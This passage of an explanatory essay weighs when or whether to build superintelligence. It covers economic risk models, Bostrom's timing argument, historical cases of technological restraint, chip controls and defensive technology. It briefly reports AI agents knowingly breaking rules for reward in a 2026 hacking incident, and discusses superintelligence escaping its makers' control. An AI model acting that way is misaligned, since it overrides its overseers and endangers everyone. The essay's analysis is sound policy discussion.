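Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If it is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the wellbeing that consumption can provide has a limit. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

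Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated a case with γ at 1.5, growth of 2 per cent and a present risk of about 0.1 per cent a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. But with these values, growth alone would be a slow route to existential security, because the risk eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year and takes over 170 years to halve.

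The case for speed is weaker when the danger comes from developing new technologies. If the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development, doubling the speed means twice the yearly risk for half as long, which leaves the total unchanged. If the yearly risk is proportional to the square of the speed, the total doubles. The safest course is then to stop before the dangerous discoveries. Speed can help again if a planner responds by spending more on safety, but this depends partly on whether one safety measure covers many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases covers many at once, while protective equipment has to be bought for every laboratory.

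A revision by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concludes that total risk is usually lowest at a growth rate above zero, which may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate can have an upper limit if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous.

These results concern speeding up or slowing down all technology together, so they are not a direct argument against banning superintelligence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that differential technological development may be safer. Safety spending in their model includes bans on risky technologies, so a rich society that gave up superintelligence could be following the policy the model predicts.

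The model leaves out rivalry. A commenter discussing the early draft in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that fear of conquest can make countries spend money on dangerous weapons however rich they are. Another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth*, argued that stagnation might be better than growth if the risk is low now and growth would raise it to a very high peak. This argument is most persuasive over a limited period, since even a low constant risk is eventually fatal.

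### Whether the danger is temporary

The Kuznets curve gives a reason to believe in a *time of perils*, a fairly short period of high risk followed by a much safer future. The philosopher David Thorstad had complained that people usually assumed this without much argument. He also showed how much depends on the assumption. In a simple model from his *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the value of reducing risk does not depend on how high the risk is.

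Suppose every century carries the same risk r and is equally valuable if people survive it. The expected number of centuries humanity survives is (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent, that is 4, and removing all risk from the present century would raise it to 5. At a risk of 1 per cent, it would rise from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because later centuries remain as dangerous as they were.

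This changes if humanity is in a time of perils, when risk is high now but will later be much lower. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk adds an average of 2,000 centuries to humanity's future. If the perils last for ten centuries, removing this century's risk adds only about 270, because humanity would probably still perish in one of the other nine. Thorstad writes in a summary on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that a time of perils is the only viable way to reconcile a high present risk with an astronomical value of reducing it.

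It is also not obvious that the danger is permanent. Humans have existed for roughly 3,000 centuries, so the risk cannot have been 20 per cent a century all along. Anyone who thinks it is that high now must believe it has risen, and then has to explain why it will never fall. Thorstad's simple model includes nothing that would make the risk change, so it cannot settle whether the danger is permanent.

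This is awkward for people who want to live without superintelligence, because they need another way to end the time of perils, such as better defences or institutions that stay reliable for thousands of years. Supporters of superintelligence can argue that a safe one would end it.

### How much risk prosperity is worth

The economist Charles Jones studied the question from the other side, by calculating how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but also brings a yearly extinction risk δ. People should keep using it until

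value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = 10% ÷ δ.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times yearly consumption. If δ is 1 per cent, people should use the AI until that ratio reaches 10. With γ at 1, the ratio rises very slowly, so they should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, they should not use the AI at all, because the ratio is already above the stopping point of 5.

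In a second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt AI. Jones calculated the highest risk worth accepting, with and without medical advances that halve the death rate:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

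For γ of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because the wellbeing it can buy is limited. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Giving more weight to the distant future can raise the acceptable risk further, since future generations would live longer too. With γ at 2, infinite consumption and half the death rate, this extra weight raises it from 30 to 91 per cent.

Jones does not include other existential risks, so in his model people who refuse AI lose only its benefits. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024) added both in an extension, *'The AI Dilemma'*, and after correcting an error in its code in 2025, found that some pause was best in certain cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse,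 because it also prevents future generations from existing.

### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered both how much superintelligence could extend people's lives and when to develop it. He took a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people already alive. He argued that, for them, developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than Russian roulette, because they will otherwise die fairly soon.

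He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once with an extinction risk of x would give people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, x would have to be below about 33 per cent for launching at once to give people more years on average.

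To find the best date, Bostrom lets the risk fall from its initial value p at a steady rate r. With m₀ for the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ for the rate afterwards, the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. With the transition risk from the simple timing model, which starts at 20 per cent and halves every ten years, the quantity is about 0.78, so people should launch superintelligence immediately. Minimising the risk of extinction called for a wait of 28 years. The answers differ because waiting now costs people 2.5 per cent a year, the chance of their own death, where before it cost 0.2 per cent.

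The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also change if people care less about years in the distant future:

| Initial risk | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait | Best wait if future years count 3% less for each year of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
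| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Bostrom also expected safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test it directly. He therefore favoured moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan is almost the opposite of a ban on building such systems, and it requires somebody to keep a very dangerous system under control during the pause.

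The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At a death rate of 2.5 per cent, about 200 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die in the first year, whereas Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. Even if people have 40 years left on average, their deaths are concentrated in later years. In the simple timing model, the first year of waiting reduces the transition risk by 1.3 percentage points, which saves about 110 million lives on average. Waiting that year therefore saves more lives than are lost during it, although the formula's optimal delay is zero.

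### Lives lost to delay

People who die during a delay lose whatever superintelligence might have given them. The old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy risk less by waiting for a safer one. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier date.

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, reply that rushing would not save the sick and dying, because superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. They also point out that medicine can advance without it. Researchers are already developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines, and narrow AI can help them. People who die too early for a cure could have their brains preserved in the hope that later doctors will revive them. They add that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to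 endanger their families for a possible cure, or asked their families for consent.

The claim that superintelligence would kill the same people holds only if disaster is nearly certain. At a risk of 20 per cent, an early launch would probably save them. The point about medicine applies at any level of risk, and Bostrom's formula supports it. If ordinary medicine raised the average time people have left to live from 40 to 100 years, the best wait in the earlier example would rise from zero to about eight years. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer delay, but he does not estimate how likely they are. New treatments need years of trials before they reach most patients. Brain preservation is much more speculative, since nobody has revived a preserved person.

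In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on moral grounds, calling the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Replying to comments on the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He had planned a second analysis that included future generations but left it out.

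Counting future generations could reverse the conclusion. If humanity might flourish for a billion years, a delay of a thousand years takes up one millionth of that time. A delay that reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a million would then be worthwhile, even though everyone now alive would die during it. Bostrom made much the same argument in 2003. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people alive today have obligations to people who might never exist.

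### Permanent stagnation

A thousand-year delay may be a small loss, but a permanent one could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a flourishing long-term future is practically out of reach without AI, so a moratorium carries a serious risk of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares would also consider it a "great tragedy" if humanity never created minds more intelligent than its own. They want a ban because they think nobody yet knows how to build such minds safely.

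Stagnation may also fail to keep people alive. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that stagnation is risky and that growth leads to safety.

But a ban on superintelligence need not stop other research. Medicine, energy and defences against disease could keep improving, which might lower the background risk. Unlike extinction, a ban is also reversible, provided later generations keep the knowledge and political freedom to repeal it.

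Bostrom worries that people would never end a ban on superintelligence. Each time the agreed date arrives, they may decide to wait a little longer. Each new generation in power may also be healthy enough to prefer further delay. A government could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what conditions would end the ban. The danger would be harder to avoid if the ban rested on a worldwide system of control that nobody could dismantle.

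### When several actors choose the date

In all these models, a single planner chooses how long to wait. Real governments face different dangers, and the best choice for one may not be best for humanity. Suppose a government believes it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by its enemies, and that superintelligence would protect it. In the simple timing model, it would do best to wait less than seven years, when the transition risk is still nearly 13 per cent. A planner for all humanity would wait 28 years, until the risk was below 3 per cent.

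Competition shortens the wait further. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when the outcome is very uncertain, but the United States and China are accelerating even though both acknowledge that AI might cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this with a model in which each country tries to act before the other. If a rival will launch in five years regardless, a country that would prefer to wait 28 years gains nothing from waiting longer than five unless it can persuade or force the rival to wait too.

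## 2022 to 2026: Whether past restraint over technology can be repeated

A country that expects its rival to build superintelligence anyway has little reason to wait. Many people who worried about AI assumed that somebody would always build it, so they gave little thought to slowing anyone down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that they had given up too soon. Some had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, yet they thought that persuading people not to build a dangerous one was absurdly ambitious.

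Grace pointed out that people often forgo or delay valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although infections were killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries have also held back nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning, mostly without any world government forcing them to. Even where nobody objects, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Penicillin is poor evidence for this, though, because it was delayed by people overlooking its value, which is not happening with AI.

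She also questioned whether a dangerous superintelligence is tempting at all. People avoid eating sand without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If a superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, developers have no more reason to build it than to eat sand. They may still build one because they misjudge the danger or would accept it for a chance of scientific glory. On this view, developers' beliefs about the risk matter as much as the money they could make.

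### How researchers chose their cases

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, went on to collect cases of what it called resisted technological temptations. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, these are cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back over harms that would not directly affect them. Jeffrey Heninger studied three, which Rick Korzekwa summarised in 2023 in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*:

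- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet artificially might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers did not run the first such trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

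Korzekwa thought that social norms explained much of this, especially where they backed up enforceable rules. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Scientists can do a lot early on to encourage or discourage work on a technology. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

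His main doubt was about who would have gained. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. If nobody could keep most of the benefit, the temptation to go ahead wasn't very strong. AI companies are more tempted because they can charge for what they make.

The way AI Impacts found its cases also limits what they can prove. Its staff brainstormed, asked around, searched the literature and picked promising examples. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases it investigated along with many it had not, including weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Such a list shows that restraint happens but not how often attempts at it succeed. If people had restrained 20 technologies, a search for successes would produce the same list whether they had tried with 25 or with 200, although the success rate would be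 80 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the researcher Matthijs Maas described a bias in the other direction, arguing that people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but mostly forget those that nobody built. The physicist Edward Teller, for example, planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would not have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which need further study. Some look doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

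The five cases below are famous, so they cannot be used to estimate a success rate either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recommend studying how people made decisions rather than relying on how an episode ended, since one large shock could have changed the outcome.

### Nuclear weapons

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A committee advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations, made it much tougher by adding swift punishment for countries that broke the rules, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only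 later.

The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. Neither side was willing to go first. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that by then both sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The number of bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

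The Baruch Plan restrained nobody, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, had an easier goal. It let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them if they promised to pursue disarmament. Other members promised never to acquire any and received help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, covers one study that argues the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

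Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) adds that satellites, seismic sensors and air sampling later made it possible to monitor nuclear activity from a distance. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

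Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, but in May 2026 they failed to adopt a joint document for the third review in a row. They are still legally bound by the treaty, but the conference's president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to the conflict over Iran.

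This treaty limits the spread of a weapon that already exists. Ensuring that nobody ever builds a superintelligence requires preventing the first one, and even Baruch's plan came after the first bomb. The treaty is not a good model for a temporary pause either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares it with several other agreements on weapons and the environment, and finds that none specifies what would end the whole agreement.

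### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The country gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons and germs are hard to control on a battlefield. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and has been in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It has never had inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

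The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The programme continued until around the end of the Soviet Union, and President Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992.

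A laboratory that makes biological weapons can be small and look much like one that makes vaccines. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies. The Biological Weapons Convention has probably helped to make these weapons disreputable, since no government now openly defends having them. But a determined country could keep a huge programme secret for nearly two decades.

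### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were useful in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol, although scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Every country in the United Nations has since joined, and production of the chemicals the protocol covers has fallen by about 99 per cent.

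A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits once it expected to sell alternatives. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay to phase out CFCs. Governments report their own production, but scientists can also check the global total by measuring CFCs in the air.

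These measurements exposed the most serious known breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although official production was close to zero. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. The cheating went unreported for several years, but it did little lasting damage because the ozone layer responds to the total amount of these gases. Bostrom thought this kind of ban could tolerate some cheating.

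### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other prominent scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody had yet been harmed, but scientists apparently complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They kept the ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

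The American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later because the feared accidents did not happen. Compliance depended mainly on local committees and on scientists' fear of losing money and respect. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used carrier DNA that officials had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved carrier DNA.

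*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept prohibitions on research. Asilomar was an impressive case of scientists acting before a disaster, but they postponed work for only seven months and then found a safer way to do most of it. It is therefore a better precedent for delaying research than for giving it up. It also did not bind anyone who wanted to do harm. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, and the Soviet programme soon applied the new techniques to weapons.

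### Cloned and edited children

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, though the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Nobody has verifiably cloned a person. Governments license fertility clinics and hospital committees review experiments, but no international body carries out inspections. The bans have been easy to keep because many cloned animals died young or had serious defects, and few parents want a clone.

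Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting, because it might prevent disease and the changes would pass to later generations. Many countries prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and nearly all scientists observed that limit until November 2018. Then the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had forged an ethical approval, and several foreign scientists who knew of his plans had not stopped him. A journalist found evidence of the project in a public register of trials and exposed it just before the announcement.

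A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Other scientists condemned him, and laboratories did not rush to copy him. Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued human genetic manipulation, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no agreement against it. The norm has therefore been strong enough to keep the practice rare, but not to prevent the first case.

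### The conditions that helped

Five conditions might explain why restraint worked better in some of these cases than in others. No case met all of them:

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Cloned or edited children | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Mostly | No | Yes, and the gas is measurable | No | No | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
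| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes | Few laboratories at first | No | Yes for the best chips |
| Cheap substitute | An ally's protection | Other weapons | Yes | Safer versions of the experiments | Embryo screening for many diseases | Weaker AI for some work |
| Demonstrated harm | Yes | Limited | Increasingly | No | In animals | Some, but no catastrophe |
| Low commercial value | Yes, for the weapons | Yes | No | At first | So far | No |

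Wherever restraint lasted, most of the people involved either did not want the technology very much or could get much of what they wanted in another way. Restraint was possible without demonstrated harm, as when Berg's colleagues paused, and with profitable technologies such as CFCs.

AI does badly on that test. A substitute for CFCs only had to cool a refrigerator equally well, but a weaker AI by definition does less than a superintelligence. It may be good enough for translation or drug research, but it will not satisfy a government that wants a decisive advantage over its enemies. Even if Grace is right that superintelligence is worthless to its builders, companies can profit from each improvement on the way there. Maas notes in *Paths Untaken* that technologies have been easier to abandon when they needed long development and earned nothing until the end.

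The evidence of harm is growing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites investigations into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face as evidence that AI agents knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. But no AI incident has frightened governments as Hiroshima did. A worse accident might, though its effects would be hard to predict. Chernobyl was an argument for better reactors, but AI Impacts notes that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power.

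Asilomar would also be hard to repeat. Berg addressed a small, young field that depended heavily on public grants. AI already employs many people, and private companies lead its development. Scientists can still refuse to do dangerous work, but their refusal is less likely to stop it.

### Whether chips could play the part of uranium

The best argument that nuclear restraint could carry over to AI is that advanced chips are hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply, and the American company Nvidia dominates their design. A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply. One author in Hatz's review argues that monitoring chips could make AI agreements about as easy to check as nuclear ones, if people develop the methods in time. The treaty proposals of 2023 to 2025 rely on this idea.

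The argument against is that AI has no real equivalent of plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and that Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Hidden chips are harder to find than hidden plutonium because they are not radioactive. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can make more copies, and developers can get more out of the same chips by improving their algorithms. AI is also useful throughout the economy, so controls on it would affect far more people than controls on plutonium do. The article recommends building on ordinary safety standards instead, such as those for medicines and aircraft.

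These objections are strongest against an attempt to control all AI. A ban on superintelligence could leave most uses alone, and nobody could copy a superintelligent model if none had been built. But people could copy permitted models and try to improve them. The article also says that export controls only buy time until competitors catch up. Such controls could therefore support a delay in building superintelligence, but would not be enough for renunciation.

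Uranium shows how a bottleneck can disappear. In 1946 Oppenheimer's committee wanted to control the mines because people thought uranium was rare. Summerscales explains that by the 1950s prospectors had found too much uranium for this to work. Inspectors could still watch the large plants that turn uranium into bomb material, but if better algorithms made large numbers of chips unnecessary, there might be no second bottleneck to watch. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

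*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that the right precedent depends on how accessible dangerous AI is. Rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI that needs large resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, while widely accessible AI may need rules more like those for genetic engineering. If so, cheaper training would move superintelligence from a system with inspectors to one that relies heavily on professional norms, which did not stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies.

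### A race the winner can lose

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI race between the United States and China with past arms races. As in those races, a country may lose, or the race may start a war. AI could make war more likely because nobody can count it the way they count missiles, so each side may think it is ahead. The new danger is that the winner may lose control of its own superintelligence, in which case everyone loses.

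Advanced AI could act against its makers, which a bomb cannot do, so both countries have a selfish reason for restraint that the first nuclear powers did not have. But this will restrain them only if their leaders believe in the danger and fear it more than losing to each other. AI development is also harder to stop at a safe level than a nuclear buildup. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful.

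Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race to superintelligence has properly begun. China does not clearly behave as if it were trying to win, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. They think controls on AI face some of the same obstacles as the Baruch Plan, so they put more hope in shared safety research. The United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want Soviet weapons to go off by mistake. Similarly, no country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI. However, another study in Hatz's review found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required considerable trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Safety methods for advanced AI may be similarly complex.

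### How many failures a ban could survive

Each of these agreements or norms survived violations. Korzekwa warned in the summary for AI Impacts that AI might be different, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. In that case, even restraint as successful as that over nuclear technology would not be enough.

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Ten countries built bombs, including South Africa, which later dismantled them, so between 68 and 74 per cent of the programmes ended without a bomb. That is a better record than many people expected. But if 31 countries or companies wanted to build a superintelligence, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of giving up, the chance that all of them would give up would be only about 20 per cent. If only three were able to try, it would be about 86 per cent. Restraint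 is therefore much more likely to succeed while very few can build a superintelligence.

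## 2023 to 2026: Defensive technology and human enhancement

Restraint can fail if a single capable developer refuses to hold back. Defences depend less on other people's cooperation. An air filter removes a virus no matter who released it, and a hospital can install one without waiting for a treaty. Bostrom had this advantage in mind in 2002 when he proposed differential technological development. Since 2023, others have drawn up more detailed lists of what to build first.

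### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023 and revised its programme in *d/acc* (2025). He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. The "d" stands for "decentralised" and "democratic" as well as "defensive", because he fears that whoever runs a central system of protection may become a threat themselves. He gives Bostrom's compulsory neck cameras as an example of what to avoid.

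| Defence | Examples | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Cleaner indoor air, tests of sewage for viruses, vaccines that many laboratories can make | An AI or a person starts a pandemic |
| Cyber | Software with mathematically checked code, programs that run in isolation, secure chips | An AI takes over computers |
| Information | Readers' corrections to social media posts, prediction markets | An AI deceives people or turns them against one another |
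| Physical | Solar panels and batteries | Central supplies such as the power grid fail |

Buterin illustrates the biological part with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, but air filters in most buildings already slow its spread. The day after scientists publish its genetic sequence, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Each case then leads to fewer than one new case on average, and the outbreak ends without anyone ordering a lockdown.

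The idea attracted some money and effort. According to the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies working on defensive technology.

The criticism Buterin found most convincing was that all this takes too long. If superintelligence is six years away, better vaccines and safer software will not be ready, so people also have to slow the dangerous work down. He suggested two stopgaps. The first was legal liability for harm done with AI, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. The second, if liability was not enough, was to require industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. By withholding approval, those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent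 for a year or two.

Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so either measure only gives people more time to build the defences. He also does not want to do without superintelligence for ever, and hopes that people will eventually connect their brains to computers so closely that they become part of it.

### AI tools for existential security

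Buterin's list is mostly of things that people could build without advanced AI. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt instead asked which uses of AI would most reduce existential risk. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends three groups:

- **Tools for judgement.** AI could make forecasts and check facts, so that leaders see dangers earlier. If rival governments trusted the same forecaster, they might also agree more about what to expect.
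- **Tools for coordination.** AI could search for agreements that human negotiators would miss. It could also inspect a secret laboratory and report only whether the laboratory was obeying a treaty.
- **Tools for particular risks.** AI could screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for outbreaks, protect computer systems or do research on AI safety.

Companies will develop many of these tools anyway, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that extra effort may bring some of them forward by only weeks or months. They think this could still matter because AI is improving so quickly. Suppose AI that can design a dangerous virus is 12 months away and AI that can screen for such viruses is 15 months away. Bringing the screening AI forward by four months would make it arrive first. People could speed up defensive tools by collecting training data, writing tests that developers can aim for, or persuading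 AI companies to reserve computing power for the work. A single group can often do these things without anyone else's agreement.

The tools can also do harm. A clique could use better coordination to seize power, and a government able to commit irrevocably to a threat could use it to extort others. Faster work on useful tools might also speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) plays down this worry for tools such as automated negotiators, which have little to do with the main work of improving AI. The worry is harder to dismiss for automated safety research, because a system that can do safety research could probably do much of the research needed to make AI more powerful.

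### Cleaning the air with ultraviolet light

Buterin's story relies on clean air, but he gives no measurements. Researchers have measurements for far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light at about 222 nanometres. The light damages germs in the air, but the dead outer layer of the skin and the tear film over the eyes absorb most of it, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Nobody has to identify the germ first, which makes the lamps a promising defence against a newly engineered virus.

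Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber where the ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five lamps reduced the level of live bacteria by 98.4 per cent. In a well-mixed room, the level is inversely proportional to how fast germs are removed, so the lamps did as much as another 184 changes of air an hour:

3 ÷ (3 + 184) = 0.016, or 1.6 per cent of the original level.

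Buonanno and colleagues (2024) found a reduction of 99.8 per cent for a mouse virus in a room where staff were cleaning cages.

The effect on infections is much less clear. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested a related kind of ultraviolet air treatment in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The treatment did not significantly reduce respiratory infections on the trial's main measure, although a secondary analysis suggested about 12 per cent fewer infections each week. Residents could still infect one another in their bedrooms or at close range.

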